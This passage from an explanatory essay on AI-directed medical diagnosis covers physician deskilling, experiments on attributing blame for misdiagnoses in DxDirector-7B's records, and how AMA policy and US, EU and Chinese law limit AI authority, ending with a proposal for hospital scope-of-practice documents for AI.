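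The timing may explain the disagreement. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish ones were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once physicians stop using the AI. That would help little when AI leads diagnosis, because a physician has to take over on days when she is otherwise relying on it, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study.

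None of these studies tested physicians who had worked under an AI director. An endoscopist using AI still performs the whole examination and gets help only with spotting growths. An AI director chooses the questions and tests, so physicians would practise that skill only when they took over a case. They might lose more skill than endoscopists using AI, or they might keep it, because reasoning learned over many years may last longer than a habit of watching for growths.

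### Keeping physicians in practice

One answer is for physicians to lead some cases themselves, which would add little time. If the physician in the example diagnoses every fifth case without the AI, her average rises from 15 to 16 minutes per patient, and she keeps four-fifths of the time saved.

Rotation may not be enough, however. The Hospitalist reports that after the Polish centres introduced AI, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The endoscopists therefore practised regularly without AI, but their detection rate in those unaided procedures still fell. If AI caused the fall, this practice did not prevent it. Practice might work better with feedback, for example if a colleague reviewed the unaided cases and told the physician what she had missed.

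Training is the other common answer. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. Pilots, who also have to take over from automation, practise emergencies in simulators. Physicians could practise taking over in the same way, using cases where the AI has already reached the wrong diagnosis. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether such training preserves skill.

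*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that hospitals regularly audit how well clinicians perform without AI. Such audits could detect a decline across a group, but hardly in an individual. If an endoscopist finds adenomas in 28 of 100 colonoscopies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a fall as large as the Polish one could go unnoticed. Auditing how well a physician chooses questions would be even harder, because there is no equally simple rate to measure.

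Trainees pose a different problem because they have no skill to preserve yet. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps while the AI was on, but once it was off they did no better than before, after adjustment for differences between patients. A physician who started her career under an AI director might similarly never learn to direct a diagnosis, so a hospital would first have to let her lead many cases under a senior physician's supervision. During those years the AI would save little of either physician's time.

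## Who answers for a misdiagnosis, and what the rules allow

Suppose DxDirector-7B diagnoses the anaemic man with simple iron deficiency and his physician approves the diagnosis. A year later another doctor finds the bowel cancer, which has spread. The hospital will want to know which step went wrong and whether anyone could have caught the mistake before it harmed him. If he sues, a court will have to decide who is legally responsible. The answers may differ, since the model ended the work-up too early and the physician had the last chance to notice, but the hospital or the developer may have to pay.

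DxDirector-7B's records mainly help find the step that went wrong. Xu and colleagues describe them as an "accountability framework" between physicians and the model, but an LLM can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or a company still has to answer for the error even if the record shows that the model was at fault.

### Finding the step that went wrong

DxDirector-7B numbers every step in its record and labels each one as the model's work or a physician's. In the headache case, the model invented a pathology finding, but a reader can see from the label that it came from the model rather than a physician. Without the labels, the reader might assume that a laboratory had found the parasite.

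To test the records, Xu and colleagues took 1,500 cases that all the models in the comparison could diagnose correctly. They used DeepSeek-V3, another LLM, to rewrite randomly chosen steps so that the steps contradicted the original facts and led to a wrong diagnosis. The altered steps could come from the model, the physician or both. They then used GPT-4o to judge from each record who was at fault.

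GPT-4o was most accurate with DxDirector-7B's records. With the other models' records, it blamed physicians too often, as the table shows.

| Party at fault | Share of its errors that GPT-4o attributed to it (recall) | Share of GPT-4o's attributions to it that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 78–81% | 60–62% |
| Model | 49–53% | 70–72% |

Dividing recall by precision shows how often GPT-4o blamed each party compared with how often that party was at fault. It blamed physicians in about 130 cases for every 100 in which the physician was at fault, but blamed the model in only about 72 for every 100 in which the model was at fault. Some of the misplaced blame may come from cases in which both were at fault and GPT-4o blamed only one.

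The labels probably account for much of DxDirector-7B's advantage. In its records, GPT-4o only had to find the altered step and read who had written it, while the other models' records mixed model reasoning with physicians' findings. Hospital software can already distinguish what a physician typed from what a model generated, so it could add the same labels to any model's output. A fairer test would label every model's output and show whether DxDirector-7B's records have any advantage beyond the labels.

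### Errors that no single step contains

The errors in this test were false statements, which are easier to find than many real errors. The mistake in the anaemic man's record is that nobody asked for a colonoscopy. Every statement in the record could be true, so GPT-4o would have no false statement to find.

Real errors also tend to have more than one cause. Suppose the model prompts a hurried physician to check whether the man's bowels are normal, and she enters "yes" without asking him about blood or a change in habits. The answer is labeled as hers, but the model's question was vague, and the hospital may have given her too little time. Reasonable people could disagree about who was at fault, whereas in the test every error had a known source because DeepSeek-V3 had inserted it.

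The test also measures how well GPT-4o assigns blame after a misdiagnosis has happened. Every record in it led to one, and GPT-4o had to blame the model, the physician or both, with no option to answer that nobody had made a mistake. A physician who reviews a new diagnosis doesn't know whether it contains an error, and physicians who reviewed AI drafts missed many errors. A high score for assigning blame is therefore weak evidence that anyone would have caught the error in time.

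### Who should carry the responsibility

In Google's design for guardrailed AMIE, the physician who reviews the AI's work remains accountable for the decision. Xu and colleagues similarly write that their model's records reinforce "physician responsibility for final decisions". The patient therefore has a licensed physician to hold responsible, and malpractice law already covers physicians. In the United States, a patient suing for malpractice generally has to show that the physician's care fell below that of a reasonably competent colleague and caused harm.

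By that standard, the anaemic man would have a good case against his physician. A competent colleague would probably have ordered the colonoscopy, and the AI's failure to suggest it is hardly a defence. The rule is harder to justify if only a question the AI never asked would have revealed the danger, because the physician is then responsible for a history she didn't take and may have had only a few minutes to review.

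The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must keep responsibility for treatment decisions and their outcomes, however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises their commentary. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed physicians at diagnosing written cases. But they argue that the right next step also depends on how much risk is acceptable for the individual patient, who may differ from the people in the trials behind a guideline. A physician may be right to depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

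This leaves less for an AI director to do than it first appears, because Parsons and Rodman count choosing tests, a large part of the director's work, as part of managing a patient. A colonoscopy can occasionally perforate the bowel, so even ordering one involves a risk that the patient has to accept. They also think that a clinician owns a decision only if she "still reasons about" it and has a stake in the outcome. A physician who carries out the AI's requests and signs the result has a stake, but she may have done little of the reasoning.

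Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is plausible, but fear of blame can also lead physicians to order tests that protect them more than the patient. The AI itself has nothing to lose, but a developer that has to pay for its errors does, so Parsons and Rodman's argument also supports making developers liable.

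*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the danger of leaving responsibility with a person who has little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

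A physician under an AI director could be in a similar position, because she would have to take over the hardest cases with less practice than before and sign off on the rest after a short review. The GPT-4o results suggest that an unclear record could make this worse, since the judge tended to blame the physician. A clear record would help her show that the model made the mistake, but it would not protect her if the law made her responsible for everything she signed.

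The American Medical Association (AMA) has argued that developers should bear more of the liability. According to an older AMA policy reported by Nashville Medical News, developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses and "must accept this liability". Under the same policy, anyone who requires physicians to use an AI must also accept the liability that comes with that requirement.

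The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from this, but its argument is good. Liability gives people a reason to prevent errors, so it should fall on those who can prevent them. Xu and colleagues chose a training reward that penalises every request to a physician, and a physician in a clinic can't change it. The hospital decides how much time she has for each review, and only she can make sure she enters a potassium level correctly. Dividing liability according to what each party controls would therefore be fairer than giving all of it to one. But an injured patient might have to work out which of the three had failed, and would need a good record to do so.

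European law is moving towards liability for developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even without being negligent. The patient still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, although a court can presume this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

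As of August 2026, the United States had largely not addressed who is liable for AI errors, according to Axios. The AMA has since put forward, or at least promoted, a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for clear accountability. The framework is a professional association's proposal, so courts don't have to follow it.

### What the AMA's policies would permit

The AMA's policies aren't binding, but they influence legislators and show how much authority organised medicine would give an AI. In 2026, the association's position is that AI should support physicians, and its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls AI "an augmenting tool that complements human judgment". Under the policy, decision-support tools should also give physicians enough information to decide well, which may include the sources and strength of the medical evidence.

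In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework for the physician's role. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports that it lists "five enduring responsibilities". These include human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology, according to Axios. The framework also states that individual tasks will change. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. He may therefore be willing to let AI do some diagnostic work as long as a physician remains in charge of the patient.

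A further framework, from October, covers agentic AI, which can carry out multi-step tasks on its own. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports its central principle, that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. An AI could therefore gain more authority over time, but the AMA does not want it to become a physician. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and against independent licences for AI "providers". In November the AMA announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

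These positions are compatible if an AI can have authority over particular tasks while only people hold medical licences. For example, an AI could earn the authority to order routine blood tests while a physician remained responsible for the patient. The AMA's policies clearly permit AI as an assistant and might permit it to direct parts of a diagnosis under a physician's supervision, but they rule out an AI that practises on its own.

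### State law and Utah's exceptions

US states decide who may practise medicine, and their definitions of medical practice generally include diagnosing disease. States license people, so an AI that gave patients a final diagnosis with no physician involved would probably be practising without a licence. The same AI could lead the questioning and choose tests if a licensed physician made the diagnosis. State law usually doesn't specify how much of the thinking the physician has to do.

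Some states have added rules for AI. In Texas, a 2025 law lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. This permits AI that assists diagnosis, and probably also AI that leads it if a physician reviews its work. California prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a health professional's licence. Illinois doesn't let AI make independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) describes the American approach as a patchwork of rules, most of which apply to AI in every sector and don't mention healthcare.

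Utah goes furthest in letting AI act alone. Its regulatory sandbox lets companies test AI under conditions agreed with the state, which can relax some of its usual rules. In January 2026, Utah let Doctronic test AI that renews prescriptions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If physicians found no serious errors among 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, so the review could miss rare problems.

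*What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes two other pilots. Nolla Health's AI treats acne from a fixed list of topical treatments, may not prescribe oral medicines, and refers uncertain cases to physicians. August AI's system renews existing prescriptions and is supposed to recognise when a person needs to step in, for example because a patient's kidney function has worsened since the last prescription. Mesko reports no results from either pilot, so the pilots don't yet show that these systems are safe.

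The Utah pilots permit an AI to make some treatment decisions within narrow limits, but not to work from a vague complaint to a diagnosis. When a patient asks for a renewal, a physician has usually made the diagnosis already, and the AI has to decide whether anything has changed. The anaemic man would fall outside both pilots that Mesko describes.

### Software that a physician can check

Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

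An assistant that lists possible causes of anaemia and cites its sources could qualify for the exemption that covers advice to professionals. An AI that leads the diagnosis would have more difficulty qualifying. DxDirector-7B attaches references to its steps, but Xu and colleagues want it to reduce the expertise physicians need, and a physician with less expertise is less able to check a recommendation herself. AMIE talks directly to patients, which the exemption doesn't cover.

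Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption can still reach patients, but the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs without a clinician interpreting them. So federal law permits an AI to reach a conclusion alone. But IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of image, and a developer could test it on a few hundred patients. A general AI director could face thousands of diseases and choose a different series of tests for each patient, so it would need far more evidence.

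In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers assessing devices based on generative AI much as physicians are assessed, Axios reports. Physicians pass exams and then work under supervision for years before they practise independently. An AI can pass the exams easily, so supervised practice would be more informative. But unlike a physician, an AI can be replaced overnight if its developer swaps the underlying model, so Mesko wants monitoring to continue after approval, especially when the model changes. The AMA has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI.

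Federal rules against discrimination also require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed the requirement when the government proposed it. A physician who sees one patient at a time can hardly tell whether an AI misses more cancers in women than in men, but the hospital or the developer could find out by comparing many patients.

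### Human oversight in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for high-risk AI systems, including a requirement for human oversight. These systems include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

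The Act therefore permits AI to direct a diagnosis in principle, as long as the physician can really oversee it. A signature alone would not be enough. This is a problem for Xu and colleagues' plan to bring DxDirector-7B to places with few experts. A clinic that uses the model because its junior doctor couldn't manage the diagnosis alone would find it hard to argue that the same doctor is competent to oversee it. A specialist supervising remotely might solve this, if they have enough time for each case.

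These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Until the duties apply, diagnostic software still has to meet the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

China's rules for online medical care, issued in 2022, prohibit AI from replacing the physician in a consultation and from generating prescriptions automatically. The Physicians Law also requires physicians to examine or investigate a case personally before they sign medical documents. An AI can advise a physician under these rules, but they would make it difficult to use guardrailed AMIE in China, because AMIE takes the history and the physician speaks to the patient only after requesting a follow-up.

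DxDirector-7B has a better chance of complying, since a physician examines the patient, enters the findings and makes the final decision. The workflow in the preprint, where physicians mostly carry out the model's requests, would be harder to reconcile with a duty to investigate personally. The Chinese government wants more AI in diagnosis. Its November 2025 plan aims to make AI assistance widely available in primary care by 2030, but as an aid to physicians rather than a replacement for them.

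### A written scope of practice for each AI

Most of these rules require a physician to be involved but leave hospitals to decide what the AI may do at each step. Liu and Liu, who proposed the five-level scale of autonomy, suggest that hospitals write an "automation scope of practice" stating what an AI may do and under which conditions, like the scope of practice for a nurse or physician assistant. Mesko makes a similar suggestion for AI that prescribes.

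For the anaemic man's clinic, part of the document could look like this invented example.

| Action | What the AI may do | When a physician takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about symptoms | Act alone | The patient reports chest pain or heavy bleeding |
| Order a repeat blood count | Act alone, at most twice in three months | The count falls again |
| Order a colonoscopy | Prepare the order for a physician to authorise | Always, before the order goes out |
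| Close a case of unexplained iron deficiency | Summarise the findings | Always |

The limit in the last row would protect the man even if the AI were confident that his diet was to blame. It would also make it clearer in advance who was responsible. If the AI closed the case on its own, the hospital or the developer would have failed to enforce the limit. If a physician closed it without looking for the cause, she would have to explain why. A court could still divide the liability differently.

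Liu and Liu also propose an "autonomy safety case", which would explain why the AI should have each permission in that hospital, give evidence from where the AI is used, and state the remaining risks. Engineers use similar safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The evidence has to match the permission, so a high score on *New England Journal* cases would not justify letting an AI close cases of anaemia in a clinic.

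Collecting enough local evidence could take years. Suppose a clinic wants to show that its AI misses fewer than 5% of the bowel cancers behind iron deficiency. To be 95% confident, it would need to test the AI on about 59 patients with cancer and find no misses (0.95^59 is just under 5%). If one in ten of its patients with unexplained iron deficiency has cancer, it would have to follow about 590 of them. Few clinics see that many, so most would have to pool their results and check that their patients and procedures were similar.

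Liu and Liu apply their proposal to existing systems and invented scenarios, which doesn't establish that it makes care safer, and they call for independent studies of its feasibility, the work it creates and its effects on patients. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could end up with hundreds of pages of documents that nobody reads, so it would make sense to start with the few actions that could do serious harm, such as closing a case or cancelling a test. The hospital would also have to update the documents. If it replaced the model, as the researchers did halfway through the Boston study, it would have to check whether the old evidence still applied before giving the new model the same permissions.
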